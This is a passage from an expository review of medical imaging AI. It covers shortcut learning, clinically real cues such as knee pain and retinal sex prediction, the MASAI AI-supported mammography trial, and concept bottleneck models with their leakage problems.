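Some researchers are trying to make models recognise when they lack the evidence to answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a check that runs before the model responds. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains models to refuse when the image is blank or wrong, though the rate at which they also refused valid images varied between training runs. Wrong images are a harder test than missing ones, because a model that had only learned to notice a missing X-ray could still answer from the text whenever one was attached. To reject an X-ray that doesn't fit the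 question, the model has to use what the image shows.

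## Unfamiliar cues that proved medically real, and evidence from clinical use

A model may also work differently from experts because it uses a cue they have missed. This is unlikely if it learns from radiologists' labels, because training then rewards agreement with radiologists, but it can happen if the model learns from what patients report or what happens to them later.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

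Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates back decades and was based on white British populations. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the scale doesn't measure.

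In 2021 a US team looked for such damage by training a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The training set had 25,049 images from 2,877 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection from which other networks learned to predict whether people avoid refried beans. To steer the network towards medically meaningful features, the team also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other findings that radiologists record.

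The table shows gaps in pain among 1,295 other patients, on a 100-point scale, before and after the researchers adjusted for each measure of severity.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

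The network's score accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, and the grade for 9%. Neither predicts an individual's pain well, since the score explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%.

Networks can recognise race from X-rays, so this one might have shrunk the gap by giving Black patients worse scores without finding anything wrong in their knees. The researchers showed that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, so the network had learned more than race. But some of the 43% could still have come from recognising race.

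A second experiment is more convincing because the team trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for roughly 21% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. For networks trained on equally large but diverse sets, the average was 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the diversity of the training data, though part of it might come from those networks recognising race.

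The team also trained the network on images from four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Most of the effect therefore carried over to clinics that had supplied no training images. The drop from 43% may reflect the smaller training sets or some reliance on cues specific to a site.

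The network seems to have detected something that radiologists don't record. Their 19 measures together explained 73% of the variation in its score, and adjusting for all of them did not weaken the link between the score and pain. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those with a score one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

The researchers could not say which features of the knee were responsible. When they simulated a rule for knee replacement that used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, and nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

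### Sex and heart risk in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks that could, using images from 284,335 patients in a British research study and a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. On new patients from each source, the AUC for sex was 0.97. The networks also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average.

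Unlike predicting sex, predicting heart disease might have a clinical use. Another of the team's networks predicted which patients would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. However, age alone scored 0.66, and the networks could estimate age from the photographs. The test group had only 150 events and the confidence intervals overlapped widely, so the photographs may have added little to what age alone predicts.

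Later studies confirmed that sex can be predicted from retinal photographs, though usually less accurately. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, reached an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 on the British research data. At a London eye hospital, their model's accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharp vision, and 69.4% for eyes with disease there. They concluded that the fovea probably matters to the prediction. But the diseased eyes also differed from most of the training images, and that alone could have lowered accuracy.

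Poplin's attention maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, without showing which property of the disc mattered. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated such maps as a source of guesses to test:

1. They trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They made saliency maps, and had software alter photographs until the network scored them as strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc.
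3. They turned these observations into 14 measurable differences and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine were statistically significant.
4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up.

In men, the network of blood vessels was longer, with more branches and junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

These differences are small. The largest was 0.30 standard deviations in an earlier version of the work, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023). If the measurement follows a bell curve in both sexes, a difference of that size gives an AUC of about 0.58, while the network used to generate the guesses scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. The 400 photographs came from only 297 patients, and the statistical tests appear to have treated every eye as independent, so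 the weakest results, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.048, are less secure than they look.

Delavari and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who at first did no better than chance at telling male from female retinas but improved significantly after a short training session on the new signs. Experts can therefore learn to use some of a network's cues, although clinics have no need to tell a patient's sex from a retina.

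Much of the signal that lets AI identify sex from fundus photographs remains unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that combines 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and disc shape, and identifies sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. The paper compares this with 97% accuracy for AI, but that figure is Poplin's AUC. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, so the gap is narrower than the paper suggests. The paper still describes the features behind the AI predictions as elusive.

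### What radiologists notice in half a second

Human experts also use cues that they can't name. Radiologists can tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones at better than chance after seeing them for half a second. In 2016 Karla Evans and colleagues found that this was true even when a woman had cancer in one breast and the image showed only the other, which had no visible sign of the disease. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reviews this and related work.

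Rapidly locating a lesion, one explanation for radiologists' quick impressions, can't account for the result for the opposite breast. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* therefore distinguishes a second kind of impression, which comes from the whole image and may reflect texture differences between the breasts of women at higher and lower risk. This is biologically plausible, because women who have had cancer in one breast are more likely to develop it in the other.

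In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists viewed mammograms that colleagues had reported as normal but that came from women who later developed breast cancer. Some of these images had no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight, yet the radiologists' first impressions distinguished them from the mammograms of healthy women better than chance. The women who developed cancer had not yet been diagnosed when the images were taken, so the radiologists can't have been responding to traces of cancer treatment.

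The effect is weak. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, replicated it and found that radiologists did better than untrained people, which suggests the skill comes with experience. Unlimited time did not consistently improve their performance, so careful inspection does not seem to strengthen the signal.

Texture linked to cancer risk might also explain why the mammogram networks that Makino and colleagues tested responded to fine detail outside the regions radiologists had marked. After a first glimpse, though, radiologists search the image before diagnosing cancer, and they can order further tests before treatment starts.

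### Telling a new sign from a shortcut

Researchers can put an unfamiliar cue through four tests:

- Does it still predict the disease after they match patients on age, equipment and treatment?
- Does it work at hospitals that supplied no training data?
- Is there a plausible biological reason for it?
- Does it predict something that later happens to patients?

A shortcut can pass several of these tests. Signs of a portable scan, for example, work at new hospitals and probably predict deaths too, though matching would expose them. Other shortcuts fail when the patients change. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that machine learning may find an answer that holds in a small group of patients but not in the wider population.

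A plausible mechanism is probably the weakest of the four. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including cases in which plausible theories misled doctors. In trials, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths after heart attacks, which they were expected to prevent. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, believing this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed otherwise. The review also notes that a correlation nobody can yet explain may turn out to be a real biological relationship.

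The knee-pain score worked at clinics left out of training and predicted later pain. Adjusting for recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index and several other variables weakened its link with pain by only about a fifth. But the feature behind the score hasn't been identified, so radiologists can't look for it themselves or notice when the network is responding to something else.

The known retinal signs of sex are in some ways the reverse. They are visible, measurable anatomical features, but too faint to account for the networks' accuracy. The networks may combine many such signs or use others that nobody has measured.

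### A randomised trial of AI-supported mammography

A model that relies on a genuine medical sign may still not help patients. A randomised trial can measure any benefit directly, even if nobody knows how the model reaches its answers.

The largest test of this kind is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could also use the software to help find cancers.

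The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This rate should be higher if a screening method misses more of the dangerous tumours.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
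| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse than standard screening if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

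The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Given sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8%, screening must have caught about 338 and 262 cancers, respectively. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have come to light in later years, and some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up can't show how many were of each kind.

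In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The additional detections therefore did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

In most of the studies of shortcuts, a model could score well by recognising a clinic or a scanner. That could not make AI-supported screening look better than it was in this trial, because women from the same screening programme were randomly assigned to the two groups. If the software did use shortcuts, they did not cancel out its benefits in that programme. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram and may have corrected some of the software's errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how safe it would be to use the software alone.

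### New scanners, patients and software

A trial's result applies most directly to the equipment and patients in the trial. Suppose a clinic replaces its mammography machines and the new images lower the software's scores slightly. Fewer examinations would then score 10 and go to a second radiologist, so some cancers that the second radiologist would have caught might be missed. Whether this happens depends on which cues the software uses. Developers who don't know those cues can't predict which changes matter and have to test for them.

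An average benefit can also hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly, as the overall scores for pneumothorax hid the patients without drains. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, but sensitivity improved only for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

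The newer version is probably better, but it would send a different set of women to a second reader, and the trial did not test how radiologists work with it. MASAI's final results came more than three years after the last woman joined. Developers can't run a trial of that length for every update, so they must rely partly on stored images, where confounders and shortcuts are again a concern.

### Approval without routine testing for shortcuts

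A product can have regulatory approval and still be affected by misleading cues. The melanoma detector misled by surgical ink had European approval. Transpara is cleared in the US and Europe, although the two versions rank some cancers differently.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

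The 37 papers don't provide an exact proportion, because the reviewers classified them by how they detect or reduce reliance on shortcuts, and such a sample leaves out ordinary studies that don't address shortcuts. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues call for standard benchmarks and automated detection tools, which would make it easier to include tests for shortcuts in routine validation.

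## Training models to diagnose through expert concepts

Instead of only testing for shortcuts after training, developers can build a model that has fewer ways to use them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts expert concepts, such as consolidation or an atypical pigment network, and then diagnoses from those predictions alone. By contrast, a vision-language model's written explanation may play no part in its answer.

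### From image to concepts to diagnosis

The model has two parts. A neural network, g, converts an image x into a short list of concept scores, c = g(x). A second model, f, which is usually much simpler, converts those scores into a diagnosis, y = f(c). To train both parts, developers need images labelled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis.

The basic idea is older than modern deep learning. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it and compared several ways to train the two parts. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

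L(y) + λL(c)

where L(y) measures the error in the diagnosis, L(c) adds up the errors in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer, and nothing ties its scores to the concepts.

In separate training, g learns only to predict the concepts, while f learns to diagnose from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, f receives g's predictions instead, including errors that were not in its training data. Developers can avoid this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's predictions, which Koh and colleagues call a sequential bottleneck.

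Joint training can produce more accurate diagnoses because it can adjust g's scores to suit f. But the scores may then measure the concepts they are named after less accurately. Separate training avoids this adjustment because it doesn't use the diagnosis to train g.

In this example with invented numbers, a model scores a mole on three concepts from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

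| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Blue-white haze | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The contributions total 3.1. The model subtracts a constant of 2.5, which leaves 0.6, and converts this into a probability of melanoma: 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) = 65%. A dermatologist can check and correct the scores, which an ordinary network does not have. Here, the dermatologist sees that the "haze" is actually violet surgical ink and sets its score to 0, which lowers the result from 0.6 to −0.6 and the probability to 35%.

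### Why a bottleneck might resist shortcuts

The argument that this design makes models more robust has three premises:

1. Expert concepts keep their link to disease from one hospital to another.
2. The model can detect the concepts reliably at each hospital.
3. Nothing else about the image passes through the bottleneck.

If all three hold, a new scanner or a different side marker leaves the concept scores unchanged, and so leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

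Consolidation has the same physical cause everywhere, which is a good reason to expect a stable link to disease, but the strength of that link depends on the patients. At a hospital that treats many people with lung tumours, consolidation is weaker evidence of pneumonia, so a model with perfect concept scores could still make more mistakes there.

Concept detection is harder to rely on, because g is itself a neural network and can learn shortcuts to the concepts. In the example above, ink affected the diagnosis by raising the haze score. A chest X-ray model could similarly learn to report an enlarged heart whenever it recognises a portable scan.

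The third premise may be false even though f receives only the scores, because a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. This problem is known as leakage.

Even if the argument works, the design excludes genuine signs of disease that experts have not named, such as whatever the knee-pain network detected.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and Romera-Paredes, 2018) describes an early two-step system. One network turns a three-dimensional eye scan into a map of tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend how urgently to refer the patient. After training on 14,884 scans, the system matched or exceeded experts' referral recommendations. It remained accurate when the second network received tissue maps from a different type of scanner. This supports the idea that the link between tissue and disease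 is stable, but the first network must still produce an accurate map from the new scanner's images. A tissue map also contains far more information than a short list of concepts.

### Knee X-rays and birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues first tested whether the bottleneck made models less accurate. They used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the knee X-rays for the pain and diet studies. The models predicted ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then used them to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The researchers merged the two lowest grades, so the scale ran from 0 to 3.

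The bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.418 with joint training and 0.435 with separate training, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. The sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data.

The researchers then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with λ at just 0.01, corrections made its grades slightly worse, because its scores no longer matched the concepts well enough for f to use the true values.

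This task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade.

Koh and colleagues tested robustness using photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They did not test the knee models at new hospitals. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, giving each species its own type of place in the training images. In the test images, they shuffled the places, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

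| Model | Error on original photographs | Error after backgrounds changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Separately trained bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The change affected the bottleneck models less, though they still misidentified nearly half the birds. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each attribute, so black wings, for example, appeared against several backgrounds in training. The background therefore predicted wing colour less reliably than it predicted species.

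Medical data may not offer the same protection. If nearly all the pneumonia cases in a training set come from one hospital, most of the consolidation will too, and a network could predict either one by recognizing the hospital. Koh and colleagues caution against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### KnoBo: concepts from medical texts

Later researchers tested the idea on medical images with strong confounders. Yan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, reported that a bottleneck substantially outperformed standard image networks on such data. According to Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, however, that approach severely reduced accuracy on data like the training set. Their own system, KnoBo, was meant to offer a better compromise. They built it in three steps:

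1. They searched medical texts for each disease and gave the ten best-matching passages to GPT-4, which wrote yes-or-no questions that someone could answer from the image, such as whether an X-ray shows ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch of lung). Each question then served as a new search. They kept 150 questions for each type of image.
2. For each question, another language model read 2,000 reports that accompanied X-rays and recorded whether the answer was yes. A simple classifier learned to predict the answer from the image's features. The skin images had no reports, so GPT-4 with vision wrote descriptions of 56,590 of them.
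3. They trained a linear formula to diagnose from the 150 answers. An extra term in the loss pulled each weight towards the sign, positive or negative, that a language model thought it should have.

The concept classifiers learned from separate collections of images, so they had not been trained on the confounded data used to test the system.

The researchers built ten datasets, each with two diagnoses and a confounder that matched the diagnosis in training. In one dataset's training images, every X-ray showing fluid around the lungs came from a patient of one sex, and every one showing a partial lung collapse came from a patient of the other. The test images had the opposite pairing. The other X-ray confounders were age, position, race and the collection the image came from. For skin images, they were sex, age, body site, skin colour and hospital.

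The table gives average accuracy when the confounder matches the diagnosis as it did in training, and when that link is reversed. The "ordinary" columns come from ten other datasets with no added confounder.

| Model | X-ray, same link | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same link | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
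| Linear classifier on visual features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Features trained on concepts, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Concepts plus a route around them | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

The paper's main gains of 41.8% on X-rays and 22.9% on skin images are percentage points, measured against the fully retrained network when the link is reversed. The skin figure may be slightly too low, because KnoBo's five skin results average 71.9%, not the reported 70.5%, which would make the gain 24.3 points.

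Each test set was balanced between two diagnoses, so guessing would score 50%. When the confounder was the collection an X-ray came from, the retrained network scored 0.1%, meaning it based its diagnosis on the collection almost every time. About 30 of the 41.8 points gained on X-rays come from raising such scores towards 50%, and only about 12 from exceeding it.

KnoBo scored 79.0% when the confounder was race and 78.6% when it was sex, but only 52.3% for collection, 45.3% for position and 38.8% for age. A score below 50% on a reversed test means the model's answers matched the confounder more often than they matched the disease. The concepts therefore reduced KnoBo's reliance on these shortcuts but did not eliminate it. On skin images, KnoBo stayed above 50% for every confounder, and over half of the average gain came from the hospital dataset, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 77.5%.

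A perfectly reversed link is also a much more severe change than most real differences between hospitals, which are more likely to weaken a link than reverse it. These tests are good at showing which cue a model relies on, but they don't predict its accuracy at a new hospital.

On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo was 2.9 points more accurate than the retrained network and 0.7 points less accurate than the linear classifier. On ordinary skin images, it was 6.2 points less accurate than the retrained network. The researchers blame the machine-written descriptions, which were fewer and less reliable than doctors' reports.

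### Comparing sources of medical knowledge

Yang and colleagues also compared concepts from PubMed (a database of biomedical research), medical textbooks, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls with concepts that GPT-4 generated without any documents. Each score below is the average of the confounded and ordinary results.

| Source of concepts | X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 73.7% | 78.2% |
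| StatPearls | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Wikipedia | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| Textbooks | 72.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9% | 77.7% |

PubMed came first on both, but the differences are small, and GPT-4 without documents came second on X-rays. GPT-4 had presumably learned much of the same medicine in training. Two medical students rated 30 concepts from each set and found all the sets highly relevant to diagnosis, but they were less convinced that someone could verify the concepts from an image. The documents may be more useful for checking the model than for improving its accuracy, because a doctor can trace each concept to the passage it came from.

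### Expert content or a narrow bottleneck

KnoBo might resist shortcuts because its concepts are medically meaningful, or simply because 150 scores can carry less information about the scanner or hospital. The researchers partly tested this by comparing KnoBo with a linear classifier given as many randomly chosen visual features as KnoBo had concepts. KnoBo did better at every number tested. But the comparison was uneven, because each concept score combines all the visual features and comes from a classifier trained on labelled images.

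Two other models in the comparison are more informative. One learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo but had no bottleneck. With the link reversed, it scored 55.1% on X-rays, close to KnoBo's 58.8% and well above the linear classifier's 30.7%. On skin images, it scored 59.1%, far below KnoBo. Training on expert concepts can therefore help without a bottleneck, though this model was 6.1 points less accurate than KnoBo on ordinary X-rays.

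The other model used KnoBo's concepts but could also diagnose directly from the visual features. It scored almost exactly the same as the linear classifier, which had no concepts, so it seems to have bypassed them. The comparison is imperfect because this model scored the concepts by a cruder method, and KnoBo also did worse when it used that method.

A more direct test is to build the bottleneck from meaningless concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) did this for everyday photographs and artificial images, replacing the concepts with random combinations of a network's internal features. With the same number of scores, the random bottlenecks were nearly as accurate as those built from real concepts. Enough random combinations preserve most of the original information, so the final classifier can in effect reconstruct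 the features and use them as before.

High accuracy on ordinary data is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on the meaning of its concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test confounded medical images, but a random bottleneck that preserves most of the information would presumably also preserve traces of the hospital an image came from. If so, having only 150 scores would not by itself explain KnoBo's robustness. KnoBo is most likely robust because it learned medically useful distinctions from the concept labels and the bottleneck limited its use of other information.

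### Weighting concepts as clinicians do

A model can have the right concepts but weight them wrongly. Pathologists recognise an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell, largely by its red granules and hardly at all by its overall shape. A model trained at one laboratory might still rely on shape if shape happened to predict the cell type there.

In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) asked a pathologist to rank 11 concepts as high, middle or low in importance for each of five cell types. During training, they zeroed one concept's scores at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. An extra term in the loss rewarded large changes for highly ranked concepts and small changes for low-ranked ones.

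They tested the models on two collections with different stains and imaging devices. As a control, they trained a version with random importance rankings. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. The table gives the average across cell types, out of 100.

| Training | Scirep collection | RaabinWBC collection |
|---|---|---|
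| Ordinary bottleneck | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random rankings | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's rankings | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The random control makes this better evidence that expert content helps than most of the KnoBo comparisons, because all three models had the same concepts and bottleneck. But the 95% margins of error were as wide as 5.6 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Rankings taken from a paper on skin concepts also raised F1 scores on an outside skin collection by 1.3 to 4.4 points across six model designs.

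He, Tang and colleagues (2025) later had less success with the method in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, where they applied it to two network designs and the same three outside collections. Of the six F1 scores, four fell, one rose by 1.8 points and one barely changed. The largest fall, on RaabinWBC, was from 27.1 to 10.2. The benefit of expert rankings therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and how it is trained.

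The same study shows that concept detection can fail badly. Before the researchers added any rankings, the network scored 99.7 on cells from its own collection but 27.1 on RaabinWBC. The cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, was mostly blue in the training images but pink in RaabinWBC because the stain was different. Cytoplasm colour is an expert concept, but here it also depended on how the laboratory prepared the sample. Using four labelled images of each cell type, He and colleagues switched off concepts that misfired and boosted useful ones that were too weak, which raised the network's accuracy from 37% to 55%. This suggests that faulty concept scores caused part of the failure.

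### A radiologist's map of diseases and findings

Most bottleneck models map findings to diseases, although diseases cause the findings. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, May 2026) introduced XpertCausal, which models how diseases produce findings. A radiologist rated the link between each of 11 findings and each of six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or absent. An enlarged heart, for example, had a strong link to heart failure and no link to any other label.

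The model calculates the probability of each finding, given the patient's diseases, as

1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − η)

where η is the strength of the link from a disease to the finding, Π means multiplying the terms for all the diseases present, and λ is the chance that something else caused the finding. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the training loss.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1 and the links from pneumonia and heart failure to cloudy patches are 0.5 and 0.4. A patient with both diseases would have cloudy patches with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.73.

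The model uses Bayes' rule to infer a patient's diseases from the findings. For every combination of diseases, it multiplies the probability of the findings given that combination by how common the combination was in the training data, then compares the results. Training can adjust the strength of a link but can't create one that the radiologist ruled out.

The researchers compared XpertCausal with a version that could learn any link, an earlier bottleneck model that diagnosed with a decision tree, and an ordinary network that went straight from image to diagnosis. The three bottleneck models received identical concept scores, so differences in their results come only from the second step, which turns those scores into a diagnosis. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

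| Model | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same model, any link allowed | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| Bottleneck with decision tree | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary network | 0.683 | 0.038 |

The version that could learn any link connected pneumothorax, suspected cancer and heart failure to "unremarkable", the finding that means an X-ray looks normal. These links make no medical sense and probably reflect noise in the data or the concept scores. Ruling them out made the model more accurate even on new images from the same collection.

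However, software extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports, so the findings may predict these diagnoses better than they would predict independently confirmed ones. All 40,083 X-rays came from a single collection, and one radiologist drew up all the links. Rafferty and colleagues have not yet tested the model on images from other hospitals, so its higher AUC is evidence of better accuracy but not of greater robustness.

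## Where concept training fails, and how other remedies compare

KnoBo performed better than ordinary networks when a confounder's link to the diagnosis was reversed, but its X-ray diagnoses still tended to follow patients' age and position. A concept bottleneck can let shortcuts through if its concept scores leak other information or if a detector recognises a concept by the wrong cue.

### Information hidden in the decimals

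Mahinpei and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues described leakage in 2021. Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for two closely related concepts, consolidation and lung opacity (any white patch in the lung). For a patient scanned on machine A, both scores are 0.70. Machine B produces slightly sharper images, which raise the same patient's consolidation score to 0.72 and leave the other at 0.70. A radiologist would see no meaningful difference. But suppose the final formula gives consolidation a weight of 100 and opacity a weight of −100:

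- Machine A: 100 × 0.70 − 100 × 0.70 = 0, a probability of 50%.
- Machine B: 100 × 0.72 − 100 × 0.70 = 2, a probability of 88%.

The concepts cancel out, so only the scanner affects the result. If machine B is in a hospital with more pneumonia, training will favour weights like these. Weights of 100 might look suspicious to someone checking the model, but a model with 100 concepts could get the same effect with weights of 1 if machine B moved each score by 0.02 in the direction of its weight.

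Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between the machines, so it can test for leakage. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) applied this test to generated pictures of fictional robots in *Measuring What Matters*. A known rule about body parts, such as the shape of the feet, determined which of two types each robot was likely to be. They therefore knew the true value of every concept and could see what happened when they corrected a bottleneck model's scores.

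| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| What people could list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with software labelling the images | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A language model's suggestions | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by software | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Giving the models correct concept values lowered accuracy with the three automated sets, although it should help a model that uses the concepts as named. The researchers then rounded each of the model's own concept scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though none of the yes-or-no answers had changed, so the models had been relying on the decimals. Corrections caused the same drop on two real datasets.

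KnoBo's concept labels also came from language models, although for X-rays the labels were based on doctors' reports. The same rounding test would help show how much of KnoBo's accuracy depends on leakage. Rounding has a drawback as a permanent fix, because it treats a faint, doubtful consolidation the same as an obvious one.

### Concepts recognised by the wrong cue

Rounding doesn't help if the detector's output is wrong. Fluid around the lungs (an effusion) is an expert concept, but Müller and Berens showed that a network can learn to detect it through a shortcut. In 95% of their training images, which came from the Stanford collection, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. The network's AUC fell from 0.79 on the ordinary test set to 0.46 when the researchers reversed the link with sex. A bottleneck model built on this detector would pass the error on to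 its diagnosis, labelled as a concept that a radiologist would trust.

Adapting a model to a new laboratory's images can also reduce its accuracy on the original ones. When He and colleagues adjusted their blood-cell model's concept scores to cope with a new stain, it reached 55% accuracy on the new collection and stayed 99.8% accurate on the original. Retraining the model on the same few images raised its accuracy on the new collection to 76% but cut its accuracy on the original to 63%. The researchers also warn that retraining on diagnoses alone may make the concept scores less faithful, since the new labels don't include the concepts.

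A clinician could correct faulty scores by hand. In their review of earlier work, He and colleagues write that these corrections often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently improve performance on new collections, but they did not test this themselves.

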